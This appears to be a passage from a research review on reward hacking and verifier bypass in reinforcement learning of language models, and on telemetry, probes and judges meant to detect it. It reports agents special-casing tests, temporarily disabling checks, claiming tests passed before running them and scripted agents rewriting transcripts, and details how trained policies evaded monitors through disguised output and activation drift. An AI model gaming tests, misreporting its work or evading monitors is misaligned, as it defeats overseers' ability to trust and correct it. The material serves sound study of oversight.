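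Liu and colleagues used execution telemetry instead. Their training environment recorded which custom kernels launched and marked an answer incorrect if none did. During training, the share of hacks on another part of the benchmark fell from about 20% to about 3%.

A policy can still satisfy a launch record with a kernel that does very little work. In one answer, the custom kernel performed a trivial sum that took 0.014% of the GPU time, and the standard library did the rest. This wasn't a bypass, because the answer was correct and the kernel really launched. Such answers seem to have been common, since the share of answers at least as fast as the reference kept rising while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. Tehrani and colleagues found kernels that did even less, copying data unchanged or adding zeros to it. Their automatic check tested only whether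 the program could reach a custom kernel, so they had GPT-5 judge the answers that passed.

Liu and colleagues then added the custom kernels' share of GPU time to the reward. They also dropped answers with a share below 30% from the training data and kept all those above 40%. These changes substantially increased the number of answers with a real speedup.

A share of runtime is itself open to padding, because a kernel can raise its share by running longer. The speedup term in the reward works against this. For a correct answer, the reward is

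1 + speedup + share of GPU time,

with the speedup capped at 3. Suppose that the reference and the answer both take 10 milliseconds, and the custom kernel accounts for 1 millisecond of the answer's time. The reward is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. Ten extra milliseconds of pointless work in the kernel would raise its share to 55% but halve the speedup, for a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.55 = 2.05. Padding loses here, though only by a little. A rule that flags short test runs has no such opposing term unless developers add one, such as a charge for computing time.

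### A record that the agent cannot edit

*Truthgate*, from November 2026, is the most thorough test of a host record so far. Ghosh ran coding agents in containers and kept evidence outside them: file comparisons, the operating system's network counters, and a signed log of every tool call. Ghosh also created Tracekit, the tool that signs the log, and so has an interest in the result. To measure cheating, Ghosh used programming problems with a test altered to fail any solution that follows the specification, which meant that any pass was a cheat.

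Three Claude 5.5 models produced 55 cheats, all of which special-cased the altered test. Fixed rules over the host record caught 27 of them, and a language-model judge caught all 55. Each method also flagged five of 202 honest passes. The rules searched the solution for values copied from the tests, so they missed special cases such as code that handles all-zero inputs separately. The models hadn't forged anything in those episodes, but detecting the cheats required interpreting the code, which the rules couldn't do.

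The same rules did much better on cheats that Ghosh had scripted, some of which used encoded values or swapped test files, catching 119 of 140. Developers who test a telemetry rule only on fakes they wrote themselves may therefore overestimate it. The judge caught all 55 natural cheats even when it read only the agent's final report, because every agent admitted the special case when asked for a report. A policy under training pressure might not admit it, and the judge might then miss some cheats.

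In all five of the rules' false alarms, the counter had correctly recorded network attempts, but the run had solved the task honestly. Rules based on the text of commands are even less reliable. An early version mistook a Python variable called `nc` for the networking program netcat.

The call log was most useful for detecting file changes. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible check in the test file, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. A comparison of the files at the end shows no change, and the edits appear only in the call log. The log isn't enough to establish the motive, since disabling a broken check is also a way to find out whether the other tests pass. In later runs, Ghosh recorded hashes of the files after every call, but an edit that an agent makes and reverses within a single call would not appear in those either.

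Ghosh also ran a demonstration with eight scripted agents, two honest and six cheating. One cheating agent claimed success after a failed test run, one deleted the failing check, one special-cased it, and one wrote a passing log without running any tests. Another read a planted password file and sent the contents out. The last did the same and then rewrote its own transcript to hide it.

| What the checker relied on | Cheating agents caught, out of six |
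|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 0 |
| Whether the tests passed | 2 |
| The agent's report, logs and final file changes | 2 |
| A transcript that the agent could edit | 5 |
| A transcript kept outside the sandbox | 6 |
| The signed record | 6 |

The rows for reports and transcripts used simple keyword checks in place of a language-model judge. The unsigned transcript outside the sandbox did as well as the signed record, so the signature did not improve detection. It does expose later changes to the record, which failed verification when Ghosh deleted four entries.

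To see whether a real model would tamper, Ghosh gave Sonnet 5.5 the same environment for 40 runs and told it in half of them that a reviewer would read the transcript. Sonnet never altered the transcript, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the tampering rate at 8.8%. It also never opened the folder that held the transcript, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do after noticing the opportunity. In five runs, before running the tests, it wrote a report claiming that they passed. It later corrected the report, so only the call log preserves the early claims.

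None of these experiments trained a model against the record, so they measure only what current models do when the record has no effect on their reward.

### Padding when the true reward is known

The closest training evidence on padding comes from another November 2026 study, which involved no telemetry. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs. Each program looks at ten features of a request, such as the tool and the user's role, and allows or blocks it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute exactly which features settle each decision. This gave them a true reward for every explanation, which was high when the explanation cited the features that mattered and left out the others.

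They then trained the model on an imperfect proxy for the true reward. The proxy rewarded an explanation for citing enough features to settle the decision and deducted nothing for irrelevant ones. After 150 updates, the explanations scored 0.940 on the proxy, but their true reward on 96 test episodes had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead, from the same random seed, raised it to 0.838.

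The model had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The explanations became shorter over the same period, so a length check would have missed the padding.

A reward for the number of passed tests has the same weakness, since dummy tests add to the count and nothing subtracts them. The experiment makes it plausible that a policy would learn to pad telemetry, but it doesn't show how quickly or how much. The size of the effect varied even within the study. In all ten replication runs, which used different software and settings, training on the proxy produced a lower true reward than exact training. The shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original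 runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. For one model, better preparation before reinforcement learning increased the shortfall from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that more capable policies may be better at exploiting the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

### Auditing a score before training on it

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether they could identify a dangerous proxy before training. They wrote sample explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and scored each with both the proxy and the true reward. The audit produces two numbers. The selection error is the probability that the proxy gives the higher score to the worse of two samples with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error. The signed gap is the average of the proxy score minus the true reward, so a positive gap means the proxy scores explanations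 higher on average than the true reward does.

The proxy that ignored padding had a selection error of 0.208. A verifier that checked only the final decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations can state the same decision.

In the original experiments, the true reward lost in training was roughly

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of updates that carried a learning signal,

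with β equal to 1.81 for optimistic proxies and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The same selection error therefore did 2.3 times as much damage when the proxy was optimistic. An optimistic proxy rewards a bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mainly withholds reward from good behaviour. The researchers fitted this formula after the original runs, and its constants did not hold in the replication. The greater damage from optimistic proxies did recur, though the data were too few to fix its size.

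A policy trained with a language-model judge finished with a true reward of 0.865, close to the 0.871 average for exact training. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge, which gave generous scores at the start of training. The audit's low selection error of 0.090 and slightly negative gap had instead suggested little harm.

Developers could audit a telemetry score in the same way. Suppose a task calls for ten tests, and the score is the number of tests that ran divided by ten, capped at 1.

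| Sample episode | True value | Telemetry score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten real tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four real tests | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Twenty dummy tests | 0 | 1.0 |

The score correctly ranks the first episode above the second, but it ties the first with the third and wrongly ranks the third above the second. The selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, and the signed gap is +0.33, so the score is unreliable and optimistic. Without the dummy-test episode, both numbers would be zero. The audit can find padding only if someone includes a padded sample.

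With a simple threshold, such as "at least four tests ran", all three episodes would instead tie, and the telemetry would contribute nothing to GRPO's comparison of them. The verifier that checked only the final decision produced ties like this in training, and 137 of its 150 updates carried no learning signal.

### Has any training run produced faked telemetry?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run in which they put a telemetry-based bypass detector into the reward and then checked whether the policy faked the telemetry. Researchers have trained policies against probes and judges, but they mostly studied changes in text and internal activations.

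Several projects come close to showing a policy fake the telemetry used to detect bypasses. In *CUDA-L1*, training taught a policy to produce misleading timings, but the timing was the main reward, not a test for bypasses. *CodeDance* rewarded a count of activity and the policy produced empty activity, though the paper reports this only through examples. In *S1-VL* (2026), another model that uses tools to work with images, the reward gave a perfect tool-use score for making no calls, and the policy stopped using tools. A revised reward gave full marks for one call, less for several and nothing for none, and the policy no longer avoided tools. The new count still can't show whether the one call was useful.

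*The Verification Horizon* describes a reward for software tasks that includes a detector. During training, a language model, Qwen-Turbo, reviews the agent's actions, and a match with a high-risk pattern triggers a penalty, so the reward depends partly on the record of actions. The detector is mainly meant to catch agents that get the answer through a shortcut, such as retrieving the original fix, not to verify that counts and runtimes reflect real checks.

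*Dr. Kernel* is the closest match because an execution record directly determined whether an answer earned reward, and the researchers then examined the answers that passed. They also trained a version without the launch check, and its progress stalled after about 50 steps. But they did not compare how often the two versions wrote token kernels, so it is unclear whether the check encouraged token kernels or the policy would have written them anyway. An experiment on faked test telemetry would need that comparison and a measure of real checking that the reward does not use, such as how many of the policy's tests fail on a broken solution.

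## What happened when models were trained against detectors?

No experiment on faked test telemetry has been published, so the evidence on penalties comes mainly from experiments with detectors that monitor other things. The most thorough of these, published by Wong and colleagues in November 2026, penalized answers that a probe or a judge had flagged. In most runs the policy still learned to bypass the verifier, partly because it evaded detection.

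### Penalties from general-purpose detectors

The experiments used the puzzle environment, whose problems come from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with 400 steps of GRPO per run and a different random seed, which mainly sets the order of the puzzles. They counted a run as a failure if bypasses came to outnumber correct answers or if the policy collapsed into junk answers.

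The researchers designed both detectors as if they didn't know about the loophole. The probe's training data came from outside the environment and consisted of examples of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The probe reads layer 22 of the model's 36 and gives a score between 0 and 1. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the same family. Its prompt described the evaluation and reward hacking in general terms and didn't mention overwritten tests. The researchers also instructed the judge to consider what the code does rather than rely on its comments. They did give the judge one advantage by using real bypasses from other puzzles to set its threshold. A flagged answer lost 3 points, the value of a correct solution.

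Before training, they measured both detectors on answers to held-out puzzles:

| Detector | Bypasses caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a bypass | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The last two columns apply the earlier comparison of average rewards, again with a solve rate of 35%. At these catch rates, the bypass earns a higher average reward than honest work under either detector, though only barely under the judge. The policy could therefore gain from bypassing the verifier without evading the detectors. Evasion increased that gain, but the high failure rate alone isn't evidence of evasion.

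The penalties also did not ensure that the policies learned to solve the puzzles. When the loophole was closed after training, policies from the judge runs solved slightly more puzzles than the untrained model, and policies from the probe runs solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than policies trained in an environment without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues tried the same approach on two kinds of reward hacking that don't involve bypassing a verifier. In a medical chat environment, the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The judge penalty reduced this behaviour somewhat, but the probe penalty didn't. In a biography-writing environment that gave extra weight to detail, the policy made up facts, and neither penalty helped.

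### Two ways past a probe

A policy can lower its probe score in two ways, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion and representation evasion. In semantic evasion, the policy learns to write more of the bypasses that the probe mistakenly scored low even before training. In representation evasion, the policy's internal activations change so that the same text gets a lower score than before.

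To separate the effect of the text from changes inside the policy, the researchers ran each answer through both the trained policy and a saved copy of the original model, then applied the probe to both sets of activations. Suppose a bypass scores 0.7 on the original model's activations and 0.4 on the trained policy's. The text is the same, so the difference of −0.3, called representation drift, must come from changes inside the policy. If the answer already scores low on the original model's activations, the text alone is enough to get past the probe.

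In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. The policy learned to write bypasses that the probe missed, and its activations shifted only after the bypass had become the dominant behaviour. This order suggests that the probe's original blind spots, rather than the shift in activations, let the bypass through. Someone who tested only the final model would find both kinds of evasion and could easily conclude that the shift was the cause.

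Earlier studies had found representation evasion when the probe was the main part of the reward, or when training directly adjusted the model's weights to lower the probe's score. Here the probe only changed a number in the reward, but the activations still shifted. It isn't obvious why, because the update never compares two internal representations of the same text. At each step, all 16 attempts at a puzzle come from the same weights, so their probe scores differ only because their texts differ, and the update can favour the low-scoring texts. The shift may be a side effect of the weight changes that make such text more likely.

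The drift was mostly local. Wong and colleagues had trained probes on five layers but used only the one at layer 22 in the reward. Scores fell substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18. They didn't change at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A probe on a distant layer might therefore remain useful for detecting representation evasion, although both probes could miss the same cases of semantic evasion.

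A more accurate probe didn't eliminate the drift. The researchers trained one on bypasses from three unpenalized runs, and it caught 92% of bypasses on held-out puzzles. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty from this probe, the policy neither used the bypass nor drifted. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed the bypass, but the average drift was −0.32, at least as large as the −0.24 with the general-purpose probe. They conclude that a probe must be extremely specific to the training run to prevent evasion completely. Three runs are little evidence for that, and it is unclear why a new order of puzzles would matter so much.

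Activation drift can weaken a probe even without any bypass. In the run described earlier, the policy never used the bypass, but its activations shifted until a probe's false alarms had nearly disappeared. When the researchers tested the probe on known bypasses, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of its bypasses, and the developers would have had no warning from the run's outputs.

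### Which blind spot a policy finds first

A detector can have many blind spots, and a policy doesn't find them all at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used two measurements from before training to predict which one a policy would find first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single "{" or "Thought process:". The original model almost never produced these answers, so before this training the researchers fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds of them occasionally.

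For each kind of fake, the study multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per step, 256 times this product is the expected number of rewarded fakes of that kind per step. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first kind of fake to take over was always the one with the highest product. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. In two additional runs, the judge accepted one kind of fake 61% of the time and another 90% of the time, but the policy exploited the 61% kind first because it produced that kind several times as often.

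A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the fakes far more often than the other judge did.

In three of four runs where a common fake competed with one that the judge accepted more often, the second replaced the first before training ended. Once most answers in a group are fakes, the policy gains only by switching to one with a higher acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues didn't test penalties, but a penalty should work similarly, with the detector's miss rate in place of the acceptance rate. The policy would begin with the missed bypass it already produces most often and later move toward those the detector misses most reliably.

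### How judged answers changed

To find out how policies got past the judge, Wong and colleagues had a language-model agent compare answers from different runs and list features that might matter. They discarded some trivial ones, and another model checked for the rest in samples from around the time hacking became dominant. The table gives the share of bypassing answers with each feature. A negative correlation means the judge tended to miss bypasses with that feature, and a positive one means it tended to catch them.

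| Feature of the bypassing answer | No detector | Judge penalty | Correlation with judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Printed test results with labels such as "Example 1" | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Prints "All tests passed!" | 0% | 2% | −0.04 |
| Starts directly with code | 90% | 64% | −0.13 |
| Introduction before the code | 20% | 37% | +0.13 |
| Remark about the `run_tests` function, such as calling it optional | 37% | 13% | +0.03 |
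| Comment admitting that the code is broken or inefficient | 42% | 6% | +0.17 |

Wong and colleagues emphasize the first three rows. Under the penalty, bypasses included more explanations and more output that looked like testing, and the judge missed such answers slightly more often even though it had been prompted not to trust explanations. A typical disguised answer might overwrite `run_tests()` with code that prints labelled results without checking any of them, then add a tidy description of the algorithm.

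These correlations are very weak. A correlation of −0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in whether the judge was right. These correlations are unlikely to be pure chance, since 37 of the 70 tested were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But answers from the same run resemble one another, so the researchers treat the p-values as approximate.

Some of the changes even made bypasses easier for the judge to catch. Under the penalty, bypasses that started directly with code became less common and those with an introduction became more common, although the judge was better at catching the ones with an introduction.

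The last row is more convincing. Without a detector, 42% of bypassing answers contained a comment admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient. The judge caught such answers more often, and their share fell to 6% under its penalty. Dropping these admissions may have helped the policy more than adding explanations did. A direct test would be to add or remove one feature at a time in the same bypass and see whether the judge's score changes.

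### Stronger judges, and judges outside the reward

Wong and colleagues also trained policies against three other judges: GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, and their penalties led to less hacking. A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of these results. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had accuracies of 86% and 85%, and each caught 67% of bypasses. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test puzzles with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% for policies trained against Qwen3 235B. The researchers say they would need to test more judges to know how robust this pattern is.

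Letting a judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's. Even for Qwen3 235B, explanations after the code were more strongly associated with missed bypasses when the judge reasoned, with a correlation of −0.09 instead of −0.03.

Evasion of one judge also worked on others. In three of the runs with a Qwen3 235B penalty, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 points. The researchers then gave the same answers to the three judges that had played no part in those runs:

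| Judge | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 points | 19 to 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33 points | 14 to 51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 30 points | 12 to 48 |

The intervals are wide, but the drops are substantial even at the lower ends. Keeping a second judge out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. All four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might help. A different type of detector may also help, as the activation-based one did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

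The penalized score itself can be even less informative. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks where it could hardcode the answer to a visible test. They penalized the policy for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which they took as a sign of hardcoding. The typical score ended at zero both in runs with little hardcoding and in runs where nearly every answer was a hack. Only tests the policy hadn't seen distinguished these runs. In the runs with the most hacking, the policy had learned to open with generic planning text, which delayed the answer past the point the detector checked. The study was small, with three seeds per detector.

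### How strong should a penalty be?

Penalties that are too weak leave the bypass profitable. Wong and colleagues expected that very strong ones would cause a different problem, because avoiding the detector would become the main thing that training rewards. To compare settings, they calculated how large the penalty was relative to the rest of the reward:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|).

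The researchers took this average over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. Almost nothing is a bypass at that stage, so nearly all the penalties in this measure are false alarms. A rough calculation shows that the probe's results depend heavily on its threshold. The researchers set three thresholds, meant to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of honest examples in the probe's validation data, but the probe flagged quite different percentages of puzzle answers.

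| Intended false-positive rate | Honest puzzle answers flagged | Bypasses caught | Approximate dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 1.08 |

(The last column assumes that all the code compiles, that one answer in five is correct, and that each flag costs 3 points. The average reward before penalties is then 1.1.)

At the lowest threshold, the average penalty is about as large as the rest of the policy's reward. Doubling the penalty doubles that ratio. The researchers also varied the form of the penalty. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount when the score crosses a cutoff, while a progressive penalty is proportional to the score, so even a modest score is penalized.

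Higher dominance correlated with less hacking (−0.65). For probes, it also correlated with more representation drift, but only weakly (−0.24, negative because drift lowers the probe's score). Squaring these correlations shows that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. The evidence that stronger penalties suppress hacking is therefore much better than the evidence that they cause drift. Judges provided no useful comparison because their dominance stayed between 0 and 0.15.

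The clearest harm appeared in the most extreme setting, a progressive penalty at double weight, where 40% of runs collapsed into junk answers. In this setting, the penalty is 6 times the probe score. A program that only prints "Hello, world!" had a probe score of 0.14 in one run, so its reward would be 0.5 − 6 × 0.14 = −0.34. A serious but wrong solution with a probe score of 0.4 would get 0.5 − 6 × 0.4 = −1.9. If no attempt in the group is correct, the "Hello, world!" program gets the better reward and training reinforces it. The runs that collapsed under probe penalties had an average drift of −0.62, more than twice that of the ordinary probe runs.

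Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive detectors even if they raise many false alarms. Their results support this as a way to suppress the bypass, but developers who follow it should watch for junk answers and for drift, which doesn't show up in the outputs. Filtering avoided the drift from probes, although policies could still hack in ways the probe already missed.

### Why the first results looked better

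The researchers' earlier blog post, from December 2025, reported more encouraging results. None of their three runs with a probe penalty ended in hacking. A judge penalty also offered some protection, although the judge was right only about half the time during training. The researchers saw signs of evasion but had too few runs to be confident about it.

The detectors in those experiments were more closely matched to the bypass. The researchers had trained the probe on bypasses from the same puzzle environment, and the judge's prompt listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example of cheating. The judge made many false alarms but caught roughly 85 to 95% of bypasses. The main judge in the later study caught 67% before training. By the average-reward comparison, a catch rate as high as 85 to 95% makes the bypass much less rewarding.

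The newer study also used ten seeds instead of three and trained for twice as many steps, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Knowledge of the loophole probably mattered most, because a probe trained on the environment's own bypasses suppressed hacking in the newer study too. The newer study found that the policy's activations can shift even when this kind of penalty appears to succeed, which the December post hadn't measured.

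### Penalties on answers can change the reasoning

Qwen3-4B answered without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before a final answer. Developers often read this reasoning for signs of cheating. Wong and colleagues note that penalizing suspicious chains of thought in the past sometimes failed to stop the hacking and led models to obscure their reasoning instead.

Wong and colleagues cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026), which indicates that detectors may have the same effect even when they read only the final output. GRPO makes this plausible because it gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If an answer escapes the penalty, the update also reinforces the reasoning before it, including any reasoning that omits the plan to cheat.

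Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed a similar spread with a larger model and a different kind of reward. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a reward model that predicts human preferences and scores only the final response, yet repeated patterns also appeared in the model's reasoning. The researchers point out that a model conditions its response on the reasoning it has already written, so habits that are rewarded in the response can carry over to the reasoning. Their experiment concerned stylistic habits, not concealed cheating, so it is stronger evidence that habits can spread this way than that concealed cheating can.

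A penalty for verifier bypass based only on telemetry could therefore also make the chain of thought less informative. The detector would not read the reasoning, but training would still favour whatever reasoning came before an unflagged episode. No experiment has tested this with telemetry.

### What a small model and a known loophole leave open

The bypass itself is probably not unique to Qwen3-4B. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the same chance to overwrite `run_tests()`. Both learned to do it across five seeds. At first they wrote replacement tests with real checks, which their own solutions failed. They returned to honest attempts for about 15 steps, had little success on the harder puzzles, and went back to overwriting the function, this time with tests that only printed results.

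How evasion changes with scale is harder to determine. Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training and that probes for them may be harder to train. A model that can reason about how developers might catch it could try a disguise deliberately, whereas the small model's disguises could have emerged from chance variation. But a more capable model also solves more puzzles honestly, so it gains less from any kind of bypass. Results from a 4-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason before answering can't show which effect is larger.

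The detectors also used only the policy's text and activations. A record of whether the original tests ran would have exposed every overwritten `run_tests()`, however convincing the explanation in the answer was. The results on disguised text therefore don't apply directly to telemetry-based detectors. To evade those, the policy would have had to find a bypass that leaves a normal execution record, and the puzzle environment doesn't measure how hard that is.

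Wong and colleagues could also recognize evasion because they knew the loophole. By running every answer against the original tests, they could identify the bypasses and calculate how many the detector missed. Developers who didn't know the loophole would have only the detector's flags to rely on.

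## Why does it matter which bypasses a detector misses?

Two detectors that each have 90% recall before training can have very different effects on training. If one misses bypasses at random, every version of the bypass is equally likely to be caught, and the policy gains nothing by switching between versions. If the other always misses the same tenth of bypasses, a policy that learns to produce those escapes the penalty entirely.

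*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the task or on what the policy wrote, as when a verifier accepts anything that contains a certain word. The same definitions work for detectors. When a flagged pass scores the same as a failure, a missed bypass is a wrong answer that gets the full reward, and a false alarm is a right answer that gets none.

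In the earlier comparison of average rewards, a disguised bypass earned more than a plain one when λ(c − d) exceeded the reward lost by disguising it. Here λ is the penalty, and c and d are the detector's catch rates for plain and disguised bypasses. If the detector misses bypasses at random, c and d are equal, so disguising a bypass never increases its average reward, however large the penalty. Bypassing the verifier can still earn more than not bypassing it if the detector misses often enough.

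### Random and systematic errors in training

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than how common they are. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, both at random. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

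J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO compares answers with one another, so this difference drives the update. While J is positive, training still favours right answers, only less strongly.

Developers who know the error rates can even cancel the errors on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment that gave 10% of wrong answers a reward of 1 and 20% of right answers a reward of 0, so J was 0.7. One correction in the paper replaces each reward R with (R − 0.1)/0.7, so right answers average a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. On six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with this correction scored close to models trained on correct rewards.

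Random errors can still damage training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 76% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so there is little evidence about other models.

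Systematic errors can change what the policy learns to do. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly kept doing the sums, but when it was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 86% under a correct verifier.

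The initial error rate predicted these results poorly. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a set range of the true sum. Halving this range, so that near misses passed on only one side of the sum, lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range taught the policy to aim too high or too low.

A bypass that the detector misses is dangerous if the policy can find it and repeat it, but not every systematic error is exploitable. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In a programming study from the review, leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on stricter tests, and the number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

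### Detectors that miss at random

Wong and colleagues tested random misses in the puzzle environment. They flipped a random share of the true episode labels to simulate detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. Before training, the real probe was 76% accurate and the Qwen3 235B judge was 86% accurate. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing the bypass and at improving puzzle performance.

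The average rewards show why this is surprising. A bypass earns 3.5 before any penalty, and each flag costs 3.0. At a solve rate of 35%, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55. If the detector is right about a share a of both bypasses and honest attempts, the averages become:

- bypass: 3.5 − 3a
- honest attempt: 1.55 − 3(1 − a)

| Detector | Bypass | Honest attempt | Lead of the bypass |
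|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 50% accuracy | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 70% accuracy | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 90% accuracy | 0.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 |

The two averages are equal when a is 0.825, so honest work has the higher average reward only if the detector is more than 82.5% accurate. Because the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, the break-even accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the solve rate.

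This calculation assumes that any honest attempt, right or wrong, can be falsely flagged. Wong and colleagues mention false flags only on correct attempts, but their figure of about 1.25 is right only if incorrect attempts can be falsely flagged too. If only correct attempts were at risk, an honest attempt would average about 1.45 with the 90% detector, and the break-even accuracy would be about 74%.

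Either way, the bypass still earns more reward on average than honest work with a 70% detector, yet that detector helped. The paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that the detector reduces the bypass's advantage from 1.95 to 0.75, so the bypass spreads more slowly while the policy gets better at solving puzzles. Solve rates also differ between puzzles, and on those the policy solves more than 60% of the time, honest work earns more even with a 70% detector.

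At its initial catch rate of 67%, the judge left the bypass a lead of only about 0.04, compared with 0.75 under the 70% detector, so it should have been a much better deterrent. But the policy could learn to write bypasses that the judge missed, whereas nothing it wrote could affect a random flip. If the judge's recall fell to about 43%, the bypass's lead would also be 0.75, and a further fall would increase it.

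### How missed bypasses take over

Missed bypasses can spread even if they earn no more reward than correct solutions. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens. They sort answers into correct answers, accepted errors (wrong answers that pass) and rejected answers, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If a detector removes the reward from every bypass it flags, the bypasses it misses are accepted errors.

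Let p be the share of all answers that pass, and q the share of passing answers that are accepted errors. The reward depends only on p. Training therefore increases p, but q can go either way. Moya and colleagues track it through its log-odds, z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rise whenever q rises. In an idealized version of training that takes infinitely small steps, the log-odds change at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖²].

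The vectors g, h and n are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. Moving the model's parameters along one of these vectors makes that group of answers more likely. The dot product of two vectors is positive when they point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones.

The paper calls q‖h − g‖² the hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passing answers. The other term, (h − g)·(g − n), is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For instance, if correct programs differ from failing ones mainly in matching the examples in the prompt, training would teach the policy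 to match those examples, which hardcoded programs do even more reliably than correct ones.

Moya and colleagues illustrate the equation with a small simulation in which two thirds of answers pass at the start. In these three cases, the leakage initially opposes the accepted errors:

| Initial share of accepted errors, q | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness as acceptance rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
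| 10% | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Falls |

In this simulation, accepted errors initially increase relative to correct answers only if they make up more than a quarter of the passing answers, a threshold that depends on the leakage. When q started at 30%, changing only the rejected answers determined whether correctness eventually fell.

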